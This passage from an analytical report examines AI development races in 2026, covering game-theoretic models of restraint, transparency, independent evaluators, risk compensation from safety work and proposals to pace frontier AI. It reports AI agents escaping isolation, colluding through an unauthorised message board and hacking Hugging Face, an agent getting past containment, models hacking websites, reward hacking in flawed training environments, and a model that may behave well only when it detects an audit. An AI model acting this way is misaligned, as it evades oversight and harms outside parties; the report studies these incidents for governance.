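A large public sacrifice would be more convincing. A cautious developer gains 18 if it persuades a cautious rival to hold back, which is the difference between its payoffs from joint restraint and from a race. It would accept a sacrifice of 12 to prove its caution, but an optimist would not. However, 12 is more than the prize of 10, and a pause of a week or two is probably a far smaller sacrifice. A deposit that a developer loses only if it crosses, like the one Tan proposes, would prove caution with less sacrifice, since a developer that held back would keep its money. Someone would still need to be able to tell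 whether the developer had crossed.

### What outsiders could see in 2026

Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026 disclosed that the company was using a model it didn't plan to release. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thinks this "Model 2" was probably the best in the world. It was only 1.5 points above the company's Mythos 5 model on Anthropic's general index of capability, or about a month of progress, but it scored 62.8% to Mythos 5's 50.3% on a test of how well a model can stand in for Anthropic's researchers. A rival that judged Anthropic by its released models would have underestimated it most on AI research, where a lead might matter most.

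Mowshowitz suggests several innocent reasons for keeping such a model back. It might be specialised for internal work or too dangerous to release, or releasing it might speed up competitors.

A developer can also be unaware of what its own models have done. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's models had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times during a test, and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic found out only after the events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records. Until then, its rivals probably didn't know either.

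Some outsiders now see much more than the public does. The *Progress Report* (2026) from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, says METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In October, Anthropic went further and gave a METR team access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people received company equipment and desks. Anthropic compared them to the inspectors that regulators station inside large banks, according to Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in set categories, such as customer data and model design. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

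METR has also examined whether AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews and took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models. They estimated that since October 2025, Anthropic had been improving its models on well-specified tasks 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR's best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up.

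The public cannot verify much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Rivals therefore learned roughly how fast Anthropic was moving, but not the methods it was using.

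The exact figure matters because Anthropic's conditional promises to wait depend partly on whether AI has doubled the pace of progress. In its public August report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version, where its central estimate was just below two and it considered an overall factor above two plausible. METR calculated that one of the leading indicators in the private version implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its own early warning threshold.

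*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Anthropic told prospective shareholders in early November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, thinks Anthropic has already met it. Anthropic didn't necessarily mislead anyone, since an estimate just below two is still below two. But a company's choice of words can matter a lot when only it and a few evaluators can see the figures.

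### Is a small lead becoming more decisive?

METR's findings are also relevant to whether openness would calm the race. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the evaluators were confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration. If better ideas explain it instead, Emery and colleagues' reasoning implies that a small lead should be less decisive.

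But the reasoning changes if AI produces the ideas, because the leader then has the better AI to do the research. Cotra estimates how much AI must speed up research labour to double the pace of overall progress. That progress comes from better methods and more computing power, so doubling it through methods alone would require them to improve two to three times as fast. Finding better methods takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and AI speeds up only labour, labour must speed up by the square of that figure, or four to nine times. Improvements also get harder to find, which brings her rough estimate to ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve.

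If each better model speeds up work on the next, a lead of a few months could grow. A small lead would then be more decisive, and telling close rivals about it would be more dangerous. Cotra calls her estimate very uncertain, and METR's evidence comes mostly from tasks with clear answers, so it isn't yet clear which way the balance has moved.

### What is known about Chinese developers

Outsiders can test many Chinese models directly because the companies publish the weights, so a released Chinese model is often easier to examine than an American one. Outsiders know much less about what Chinese developers have not released and how fast their research is going. They also know much less about what precautions these developers take, since few had published safety tests by 2025.

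METR lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as companies it has worked with on pilot risk assessments, but no Chinese developer. The Chinese government may inspect its own developers privately, but American companies still have to infer their rivals' progress from released models and rough estimates of their chips. Each side can therefore believe whatever suits it. An American company that wants to race can assume that Chinese developers are close behind and careless, and a Chinese company can assume that an American one is holding back something much better than it has released.

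### Capability, safety and restraint

People who call for more transparency in AI may want a developer to disclose how capable its systems are, to disclose how safe they are, or to prove that it is holding back. The developer may have reasons to hide or exaggerate its systems' capability, their safety, and its own restraint.

| What a developer could reveal | Why it might hide it | Why it might exaggerate it |
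|---|---|---|
| Capability | Rivals could copy its methods or speed up in response, and it might trigger its own safety rules | To attract investors or discourage rivals |
| Safety | It might expose the company to lawsuits or help attackers | To reassure customers and regulators |
| Restraint | Investors might object, and rivals might take advantage | To get credit for caution and persuade others to hold back |

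Emery and colleagues describe a dilemma for companies that publish research and demonstrate new abilities, which brings the prestige they need to raise money but also helps their competitors. An outside evaluator can ease this dilemma by reporting the result and keeping the method secret. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives this as a reason for granting METR access, since some safety-relevant information is commercially sensitive or useful to malicious actors. However, the evaluator is another possible source of leaks. METR reported two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of a key to public models, though it believes the attackers got no sensitive information.

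Being open about safety can start a race. Suppose one developer proves that its system carries only a 5% risk of catastrophe, while its rival's carries 20%. The rival now knows that the first developer will cross. In the running example, the rival expects −14 if it abstains and −12 if it races, so it races with the more dangerous system. This raises the chance of catastrophe from 5% to 12.5%. Proof that a developer is careful reassures its rival only if the rival can tolerate losing. If the rival's payoff from losing were −2 instead of −10, it would expect −6.4 from abstaining and −8.2 from racing, so it would abstain.

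A company may also be unable to show how safe it is, even if it wants to. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February report on the risks from automated research and found that the evidence didn't adequately support the conclusion. The report relied partly on a staff survey. METR criticised the survey's sample size and framing, and added that such surveys rarely produce well-calibrated answers.

In *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), METR accepted that transparency sometimes conflicts with security. It asked companies to publish how they would decide whether to scale up, disclose dangerous capabilities and manage the risks of internal use. It also wanted stronger protection for whistleblowers, so outsiders could trust that companies were following those policies.

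Proof of restraint would help most with the problem of the optimist. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, firms can stop racing because each sees the other stop. But restraint is also the hardest thing to prove. A developer can prove that it has a capability by demonstrating it once, but to prove restraint it must show that it isn't training or using a more capable system anywhere. A loss curve, which tracks how a model's errors fall during training, can show how one run went but not whether another is under way.

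Evaluators inside a company could notice if it stopped training, but they would find a slowdown harder to measure. If Anthropic slowed from twice the old rate to one and a half times, both figures would lie within the confidence interval that METR reached after eleven weeks. Evaluators at Anthropic also can't tell whether a rival that admits no evaluators has slowed at all.

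## Let safety work move the danger point

Safety work reduces risk if AI developers would have raced anyway, but it can start a race if fear of catastrophe was all that held them back. The climate experiments could not show this, because a wheel set the danger point and the students could not move it, only stay short of it. In AI, better safeguards may change how much capability is dangerous.

### Dangerous relative to what

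On the earlier capability scale from 0 to 20, danger might begin at level 5 with today's safeguards but at level 8 with better ones. A system at level 7 would then be past the danger point today but short of it after the improvement. Economists call a danger point endogenous if the players' own choices can move it.

Moving the danger point also changes the probability of catastrophe, *p*. Suppose developers know only that the danger point is equally likely to be anywhere from capability level 6 to 11. A system at level 7 then has a 20% chance of being past it. Safety work that raises the whole range by 0.75 cuts that chance to 5%, though the system is as capable as before.

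Developers' own safety rules tie required safeguards to capability levels. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a model with "High" capability until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. A model with "Critical" capability needs such safeguards even during development. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that High capability could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, while Critical capability could introduce new ones. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* worked similarly.

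In August 2026, OpenAI reported preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the Critical threshold for hacking. OpenAI's rules then called for stronger safeguards during development as well as before release.

Rules like these let companies go further as their safety work improves. Suppose a company's safeguards hold the risk from each new model to 1%. Ten models then carry a total risk of about 9.6%, and faster safety work just brings the tenth model sooner.

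### From 20% to 5%

In the running example, two developers that race at a 20% risk each expect a payoff of −18. If safety work cuts the risk to 5%, each developer's expected payoff rises to −4.5.

Now suppose both developers were holding back, which is an equilibrium when the risk is 20%. If safety work cuts the risk to 5%, a developer that crosses alone expects to gain 5, so restraint is no longer an equilibrium. Both cross, and each developer's expected payoff falls from 0 to −4.5. The safety work has made each system four times safer, but it has raised the chance of catastrophe from zero to 5%.

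The table shows other levels of risk, assuming in the third column that the developers hold back whenever restraint is an equilibrium.

| Risk if someone crosses | How sure each must be that its rival will hold back | Payoff if they hold back when they can | Payoff if they race anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 44% | 0 | −18 |
| 12% | 81% | 0 | −10.8 |
| 9% | No level is enough | −8.1 | −8.1 |
| 5% | No level is enough | −4.5 | −4.5 |
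| 1% | No level is enough | −0.9 | −0.9 |

Safety work makes restraint more fragile even before it brings the danger down to 10%. At 12%, holding back is still the best reply to a rival that holds back, but each developer needs to be nearly twice as sure that the other will hold back as it would at 20%. Developers that were holding back fare worst when the danger is just below 10%, where it is still large but no longer deters them. Any further safety work from there helps.

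Whether safety work is worth doing depends on how likely the developers were to race without it. If the work cuts the risk from racing from 20% to 5% but makes the developers certain to race, it lowers the overall chance of catastrophe only if they had more than a 25% chance of racing anyway, since 25% of 20% is 5%. That threshold falls to 5% if the work cuts the risk to 1%, and rises to 45% if it cuts the risk only to 9%.

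The loser's loss, *L*, matters too. If *L* is 0, perhaps because the winner shares the benefits widely, two racing developers each expect (1 − *p*) × 5 − 90*p*, which is positive when *p* is below 5/95, or about 5.3%. At 5%, each expects +0.25, so both would rather race than hold back together, and safety work has helped them in either case. People outside the race might disagree, since they would bear the same 5% risk.

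Apart from a few pauses, the leading developers raced throughout 2026, so safety work was probably reducing risk. If they agreed to hold back, safety work might no longer reduce risk, because the danger would help keep the agreement together and lowering it could weaken the agreement.

### When developers spend safety on speed

Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* introduces an interactive version of a model of the trade-off between safety and performance, developed by political scientist Robert Trager and several co-authors. The announcement describes a hypothetical case in which researchers find a cheap way to align many AI systems and explain it to every company and government, but several years later the systems that companies deploy are as risky as ever.

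The explanation is risk compensation, the tendency to take more risk when an activity becomes safer. The breakthrough lets a company build a safer system with the same performance, or a more powerful one with the same risk. Competition pushes the company towards building the more powerful system.

Safety work always reduces risk in this model if companies are already at the "performance boundary", where further performance is prohibitively expensive. Companies that care little about safety are the most likely to be there, so small safety improvements may do the most good among them. More careful companies have held some performance back, and a small safety improvement may persuade them to release it.

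Modeling Cooperation thinks safety work is highly unlikely to increase total risk in practice, because this would require restrictive assumptions about the technology and the contest. The model in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), from the same group of researchers, produces such an increase more easily. In this model, two states compete to deploy a technology. In each period, a state can wait and learn more, deploy the most powerful version it can build, or, once it knows enough, deploy a weaker version that it understands better. A disaster lowers both states' payoffs by 1, and losing lowers a state's payoff by *e*, the enmity between them.

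In an example with *e* = 0.3, one state starts with a lead. If the most powerful version carries a risk above about 20%, there is an equilibrium in which neither state deploys anything while the lead lasts. If the risk is below about 17%, the only equilibrium has both states always deploying the most powerful version they have. In the model, cutting that version's risk from 22% to 16% raises the overall chance of disaster from about 4% to about 17%. Even a cut to 5%, the lowest risk in the example, leaves the overall chance at about 5%.

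As in the running example, safety work is more likely to help when the states would have taken the risk anyway. Stafford and colleagues find that this happens more often when enmity is high, because losing is then so bad for states that they deploy dangerous versions regardless.

The two models differ mainly in how many options they allow. A company that can adjust performance gradually takes a little more risk when safety improves, while a state with only two or three versions to choose from may jump to a much more dangerous one. Real developers have many options between stopping and racing, so risk compensation probably reduces the benefit of safety work more often than it reverses it. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* adds that models of this kind assume developers choose safety measures by comparing their benefits with their costs, which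 developers don't necessarily do.

Cheaper computing power can have a similar effect. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models developers who divide their computing power between safety and performance. Safety becomes harder as performance improves, at a rate set by a number, *θ*. If performance rises by 1% and safety spending stays the same, the odds of avoiding a disaster fall by about *θ*%.

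Suppose safety and performance each grow with the square root of the computing power used for them, and a developer starts with a 5% risk. If it quadruples the computing power for both, the risk falls to 3.6% when *θ* is 0.5 but rises to 6.9% when *θ* is 1.5. The risk stays the same when *θ* is 1. Jensen and colleagues find that when *θ* is above 1, a higher price for computing power makes identical competitors safer.

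### Drivers, pilots and a lab without rivals

Risk compensation doesn't require a race. *Notes on risk compensation* models a single lab that chooses the capability *C* of the system it deploys, while outsiders do an amount *S* of safety work. In one version, the chance of survival is e^(−*C*/*S*). The lab's payoff is *C* + 1 if it survives and 0 if it doesn't, so life without AI is worth 1. The lab does best by choosing *C* = *S* − 1.

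| Safety work | Capability the lab chooses | Chance of survival | Chance of survival if capability can't exceed 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 61% | 61% |
| 4 | 3 | 47% | 78% |
| 10 | 9 | 41% | 90% |

When there is no limit to what the lab can gain from more capability, more safety work makes survival less likely. When there is a limit, survival becomes less likely at first and then more likely as safety work increases, because a lab that has reached the limit gains nothing by using the extra safety to pursue more capability.

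The lab chooses to take these risks, and its expected payoff rises with every improvement in safety. But in a draft bachelor's thesis, *Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races*, Currie (2026) finds that safer AI can make two competing teams worse off, though never a single planner.

Aviation seems to fit this pattern only up to a point. If planes crashed as often as the Wright brothers' prototypes did, hardly anyone would fly and there would be few crashes. Planes became safe enough for wide use, which brought more accidents, and later improvements greatly reduced crashes per flight. Passengers would gain little from riskier flights, so airlines don't use the extra safety to fly faster.

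The evidence from roads is mixed. *Notes on risk compensation* cites the economist Sam Peltzman's 1975 conclusion that drivers had largely cancelled out improvements in car safety by driving more dangerously. But Modeling Cooperation mentions seat belts and bicycle helmets as cases where risk compensation usually leaves some of the benefit. Evidence for a large effect is apparently especially strong in NASCAR racing. A racing driver who goes slightly faster is much more likely to win, and an AI developer's position is more like that driver's than an airline's.

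An experiment simulating an AI race suggests that competitors may respond less to risk than these models assume. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) analysed the choices of 338 people who competed in pairs. In each round, a player moved forward 1 step by choosing "Safe" or 1.5 steps by choosing "Unsafe". Unsafe choices also paid more immediately, but raised the player's chance of a setback at the end if they won or tied. The maximum chance was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

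In the experiment, players chose Unsafe about as often when the maximum risk was 60% as when it was 90%. They were more likely to choose it if their opponent had just done so, and falling behind also seemed to encourage it. If developers behave like this, reducing the risk through safety work won't lead many of them to race, so most of the benefit will remain. But the setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, so the experiment doesn't show how people respond to a shared catastrophe.

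### Whether safety can keep up

Faster safety work can also make developers more willing to wait. In the September paper by Fudenberg and Koh, a safety threshold rises steadily, and a disaster can happen only while the leading firm's capability is above it. Firms can race at full speed or pace themselves by staying level with the threshold. When safety improves faster, firms that pace themselves give up less growth.

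Suppose a firm's profit grows at a rate of 2 for each unit of its own capability and shrinks at a rate of 1 for each unit of its rival's. Capability can grow by at most 1 per unit of time, and disaster strikes at a constant rate of 0.3 per unit of time whenever capability is above the threshold.

| Speed of safety progress | Disaster rate needed to sustain pacing | Disaster rate above which constant racing stops being an equilibrium | Result at a rate of 0.3 |
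|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | Only racing |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.4 | Either |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 | Only pacing |

Safety work supports restraint if it lets developers build more without crossing the danger point, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model. It undermines restraint if it only makes crossing less dangerous, as in the running example, where developers that held back gained nothing from it. Most real safety work probably does some of both.

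The two firms can't affect how fast the threshold rises, so the model doesn't show whether they would pay for the safety work themselves. It does suggest how hard it would be for safety to keep up with a faster race. If capability's top speed rose from 1 to 1.9, in line with METR's estimate for Anthropic, while safety progress stayed at 0.8, the disaster rate needed to sustain pacing would rise from 0.2 to 1.1. Even if safety progress also sped up 1.9 times, the required rate would be 0.38, and pacing would no longer be an equilibrium at a disaster rate of 0.3. This is because the required rate depends on the gap between the two speeds, which grows when both increase in proportion.

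Evidence from 2026 suggests that safeguards were trailing capability, at least at OpenAI. In August, the company said that rapid progress in its own research made work on monitoring, alignment and containment urgent. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI was tightening network access across its research systems and rewriting its framework. Yet an agent in training got past the restrictions in September. This was one containment failure at one company, and it is weak evidence about whether methods for giving models good aims are keeping up.

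The effect of safety work also depends on whether its methods still work on stronger models, as Gan assumes they do. In Gan's model, a year of safety research cuts the danger at every later level of capability to about 36% of what it would have been. If only half of that knowledge carried over to stronger models, the danger would fall to only about 60%. The September incident is a reason for caution about the 36% figure, since a safeguard that works on one model may not work on the next.

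Even when knowledge carries over fully, Gan finds that devoting more computing power to safety is a poor substitute for time. Labs in the model normally devote 5% of their computing power to safety. Raising this to 25% speeds up their learning only about 1.6 times, because half of normal learning needs no dedicated computing power and the other half has diminishing returns. If every lab had to devote 25%, the chance of catastrophe in a race would fall from 75% to 54%. A common limit on the speed of research would cut it to 4%. Both results depend on the assumed 75%.

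### Who gains from a safety result

Any developer can adopt a published method for training models to behave well, while OpenAI's monitoring reduces only the risk from its own models. But even a safeguard limited to one developer's models helps rivals, because a catastrophe would harm them too.

Suppose both developers in the running example are racing at a 20% risk, and one finds a method that cuts its own risk to 5%.

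| What the developer does with the method | Its payoff | Its rival's payoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves it unused | −18 | −18 | 20% |
| Uses it and keeps it secret | −10.5 | −12 | 12.5% |
| Uses it and gives it away | −4.5 | −4.5 | 5% |

The developer gains 6 by giving the method away, because its rival might win and would then be less likely to cause a catastrophe. The developer would still gain if sharing helped the rival so much that the developer's own chance of winning fell from 50% to 19%. Companies usually protect their discoveries because sharing them helps competitors. Here sharing also benefits the discoverer, which may even be more willing to fund research that it intends to publish.

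This is a reason to expect some sharing even between bitter rivals. It also supports part of Amodei's case for a race to the top.

However, rivals may not adopt the method. *Technical AI safety research plausibly increases p(doom)* argues that financial incentives may lead reckless labs to reject even convincing safety research, while cautious labs resist the same pressure because of their leaders' values. If so, safety work could slow only the cautious labs. Suppose a cautious developer cuts its risk from 10% to 5%, but the effort lowers its chance of winning from 50% to 30% against a rival with a 20% risk. The chance of catastrophe then rises from 15% to 15.5%.

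Jensen and colleagues find a similar problem with subsidies. A large enough subsidy for one developer's computing power can make the risk as low as desired, because rivals can no longer compete and the developer can concentrate on safety. A small subsidy may intensify the race. Subsidising a developer usually helps if it is much more safety-conscious than its rivals, but often makes things worse if it is only somewhat more so.

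Some safety methods also make products better. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, makes AI more reliable. *Notes on risk compensation* suggests it may also have made some labs comfortable releasing more capable models than they otherwise would. A developer that shares such a method also helps its rival commercially, and may decide that the added safety isn't worth helping a competitor.

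The case for sharing safety results is weakest when developers are holding back. If both hold back at a 20% risk, publishing a method that cuts the risk to 9% ends their restraint at nearly the worst point. Stafford and colleagues therefore suggest that researchers should sometimes wait to share safety results until they can reduce the danger substantially, though they don't think such research is always harmful. Secrecy is also a problem, because a developer that found the method and didn't share it would have a reason to cross alone.

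A leader could instead offer to share some technical knowledge if the follower gives up another kind of technology, a deal that Stafford and Trager (2022) model in *The IAEA Solution*. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use nuclear technology peacefully and checks that they aren't diverting it to weapons. According to Jensen and colleagues' summary, the leader has a reason to offer such a deal if the follower is not too close in capability. That condition may be hard to meet in AI, where followers trail by only months.

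### Adaptation and carbon removal

Protection can backfire in the climate game too. Adaptation, such as building sea walls, reduces the damage from warming. In the chip game, it would reduce the €15 loss. If adaptation cut the loss to €8, everyone giving 15 chips would still be an equilibrium, because the loss only has to be at least €5.25. But if it cut the loss to €4, the students would have no reason to cooperate, and each would end with €7 instead of €12.50.

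The same can happen in AI if people get better at limiting the damage from a catastrophe. Amodei expects AI systems to be among the best tools for defending against AI that others build carelessly or misuse. If such defences cut *D* from 90 to 30 in the running example, the dividing line would rise from 10% to 25%. Two developers that had been holding back at a 20% risk would then race, and each would have an expected payoff of −6.

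But adaptation doesn't reward any country for going first. A student who stops buying chips saves money, but doesn't save more by stopping before the others. A country with a good sea wall may care less about emissions, but it doesn't gain power over its rivals by emitting before they do. Adaptation also mainly protects the people who pay for it, whereas a safeguard on a dangerous AI system protects everyone.

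Carbon removal gives countries more room to emit, much as AI safety work gives developers more room to build. But safer AI can reduce the loss from crossing the danger point, whereas carbon removal is one of the ways to cooperate in the chip game, where the €1 chips represent it. If the price of those chips fell to €0.50, everyone giving 15 chips would be an equilibrium at any loss above €2.75, down from €5.25. If it fell below €0.20, students would have a reason to buy all their chips even when the danger point could be anywhere between 100 and 200, as long as the others did the same.

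Carbon removal can still encourage countries to take risks if they count on it before it exists. A government that expects cheap removal in 2050 may burn more coal now, and the world could pass the danger point if the technology falls short. This is risk compensation, much like when a developer builds a more capable system because it expects better safeguards later. But unlike a more capable system, the extra carbon dioxide does not give the country a lead that its rivals have to match.

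## Test the rebuilt game on the 2026 proposals to slow AI

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems. By December, OpenAI and Anthropic were debating in public how to measure a shared speed limit for AI. During those five months, developers matched each other where doing so required little sacrifice. One would expect this early in a coordination game, but also from companies that wanted to look careful.

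### An accident and a letter

OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack when they broke into Hugging Face. METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had been communicating through an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. They mostly seemed to be trying to find out how the test would score them. Amodei stressed that the agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task and had sacrificed themselves for the success of the group. The damage was small, but he feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers, at a cost of perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars.

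At the end of July, over 1,000 employees of frontier developers signed an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. Pacing means deliberately slowing, but not stopping, the growth of AI capability so that safety work can keep up. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI development (quoted in Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *How to pace the US frontier*). They wanted a way to slow down later, so their employers could agree without giving anything up.

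Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project answered the letter with four options for the American government. It could order a temporary pause. It could make companies spend, for example, at least 70% of their computing power on serving customers and 25% on safety work that they publish. It could let companies use only models at least nine months old for AI research. Or it could set a maximum level of risk, such as a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month (about 11% over a year), and have outside assessors enforce it.

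### What Amodei asked for and what Anthropic did

Amodei's September essay argued for slowing down because of the Hugging Face incident and because AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, which is called recursive self-improvement. He thought a pause had made little sense in 2023 because researchers could learn little about the dangers of stronger models from the weak ones they had. By 2026 he believed an extra year or two of work on current models could greatly reduce the risk.

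He proposed three steps.

- Every frontier developer gives outside evaluators access similar to an employee's.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed only to the first step. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, publicly agreed with the call to slow down. The White House accord on superintelligence followed the same month. Altman later described it as an agreement to establish standards and best practices for safety, which leaves open how much capability anyone would give up.

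Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei's second essay appeared on November 30. In it, Amodei outlined a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing. Under the speed limit, a company that finished a significantly stronger model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to make future models more capable, and a government agency could lengthen the wait. Amodei also wanted the government to be able to block models that posed an unacceptable risk, including those a company used only internally.

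Acting alone, Anthropic also promised to try a 14-day waiting period and delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's explanation that the company wanted better alignment and more secure model weights. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, whereas OpenAI's pauses had each followed one. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

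The AI Futures Project's modelling suggests that the delay pushes dangerous capabilities back by only two or three days. This is the median estimate Lifland reports, though he thinks it is slightly too low. Research continued during the delay, so Anthropic could use improved methods when training began. The same modelling suggests that a 14-day waiting period kept up throughout the period of rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and a 60- to 90-day waiting period would delay it by about two months.

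### What pretraining loss measures

Developers train a language model in two main stages, pretraining and then reinforcement learning. In pretraining, the model learns to predict each token in a huge amount of text from the tokens before it.

Pretraining loss measures how wrong a model's next-token predictions are on text it has not seen. If the model gives the correct next token a probability of 50%, its loss on that token is −ln(0.5), or about 0.69. At 90% the loss is 0.11, and at 1% it is 4.6. The pretraining loss is the average over many tokens, which researchers also call "log-perplexity".

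On November 22, OpenAI's chief scientist published *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which reports the loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 on some of the company's own code. GPT-4o had a loss of 0.904, and an unreleased model from November had a loss of 0.732. If these figures use natural logarithms, the typical probability the models gave the correct token rose from about 40% to about 48%.

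Pachocki expected further transformative abilities to appear at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, without knowing what they would be. He proposed that developers agree on "common limits", based on loss and other measurements, and not cross them until they reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. His example was a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the passage proposing these limits in full.

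Such a limit would soon matter. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that OpenAI's pretraining loss had fallen by about 0.156 a year since early 2026, seven times as fast as before. At that rate, it would fall from 0.732 to 0.70 in about two and a half months and to 0.68 in four. At the old rate, reaching 0.70 would take almost a year and a half. Part of the acceleration could be an artefact of the measurement, as the philosopher Toby Ord suspects. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) doubts this, but notes that OpenAI used only a small amount of test data.

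Loss has advantages as a basis for a limit. It summarises broad ability in one number and reaches a ceiling more slowly than most benchmarks. Developers can also measure it before they begin reinforcement learning, which may introduce its own dangers.

### Why Kaplan wanted more than one number

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He praised Pachocki's disclosure and published Anthropic's own figures. He called loss an excellent research tool because researchers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit.

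Pretraining loss does not reflect what a model later learns in reinforcement learning. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports Kaplan's comparison of four OpenAI models. The capability scores come from Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
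| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. Kaplan, quoted in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026), says that a low loss shows a model is at least fairly capable, but a high loss does not show that it is weak.

The second drawback is that a developer can make its loss look worse while giving up almost nothing. Customers don't pay for a low loss, so a company could change the end of pretraining to raise it without weakening the finished product. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z, which would have an infinite loss on text containing that letter but could still be extremely capable. Auditors would catch that trick, but a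 company might also switch to a different training objective for good reasons, and then nobody could be sure whether it was cheating.

Faking a low capability score is harder. A company would have to sell a worse product or lie about a good one.

Kaplan's third objection was that a limit on pretraining would push developers towards heavier reinforcement learning. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments for this, and a flaw in one can train a model to maximise its score instead of doing the task. According to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), the company has evidence that flawed environments contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan also compared four Claude models given the same later training. Misbehaviour scores in automated audits fell from 3.19 for the smallest to 2.67 for the largest, which suggests that stronger pretraining makes alignment easier. But the largest model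 also showed the most signs of detecting that it was being tested, so it may have behaved well only because of the audit.

There is also a risk in the other direction. OpenAI found that models with a lower loss can do more without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less for monitors to read. Kaplan accepted this but expected monitors to improve along with the models. Neither company has shown which risk is greater.

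He therefore proposed keeping loss as an early warning and also tracking capability after training, the ability to evade monitors, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Embedded evaluators would check these on unreleased models. He thought the measures could be combined with Amodei's waiting period.

The choice of measure affects who has to stop first. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word, which lowers their loss per token and would make them look closer to any fixed limit than OpenAI's. OpenAI staff replied that adjusting for this was not hard. Kaplan's preferred measure, the capability index, doesn't obviously favour Anthropic either. Anthropic's best released model scored 179.4 and OpenAI's scored 176.4, although Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal set-up. On those figures, a shared capability limit would stop Anthropic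 first, so self-interest does not easily explain this part of Kaplan's reply.

A limit on computing power would be easier for outsiders to check, but it would miss much of the danger. Kaplan disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, the level at which AI safety laws in California and New York begin to apply. Some of those models had advanced the frontier.

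### The five features of each proposal

The proposals differ on the same five features that separate AI from the climate game.

| Proposal | What a developer gives up | Who could gain by breaking it | Who must join | What outsiders can check | Does the limit move with safety work? |
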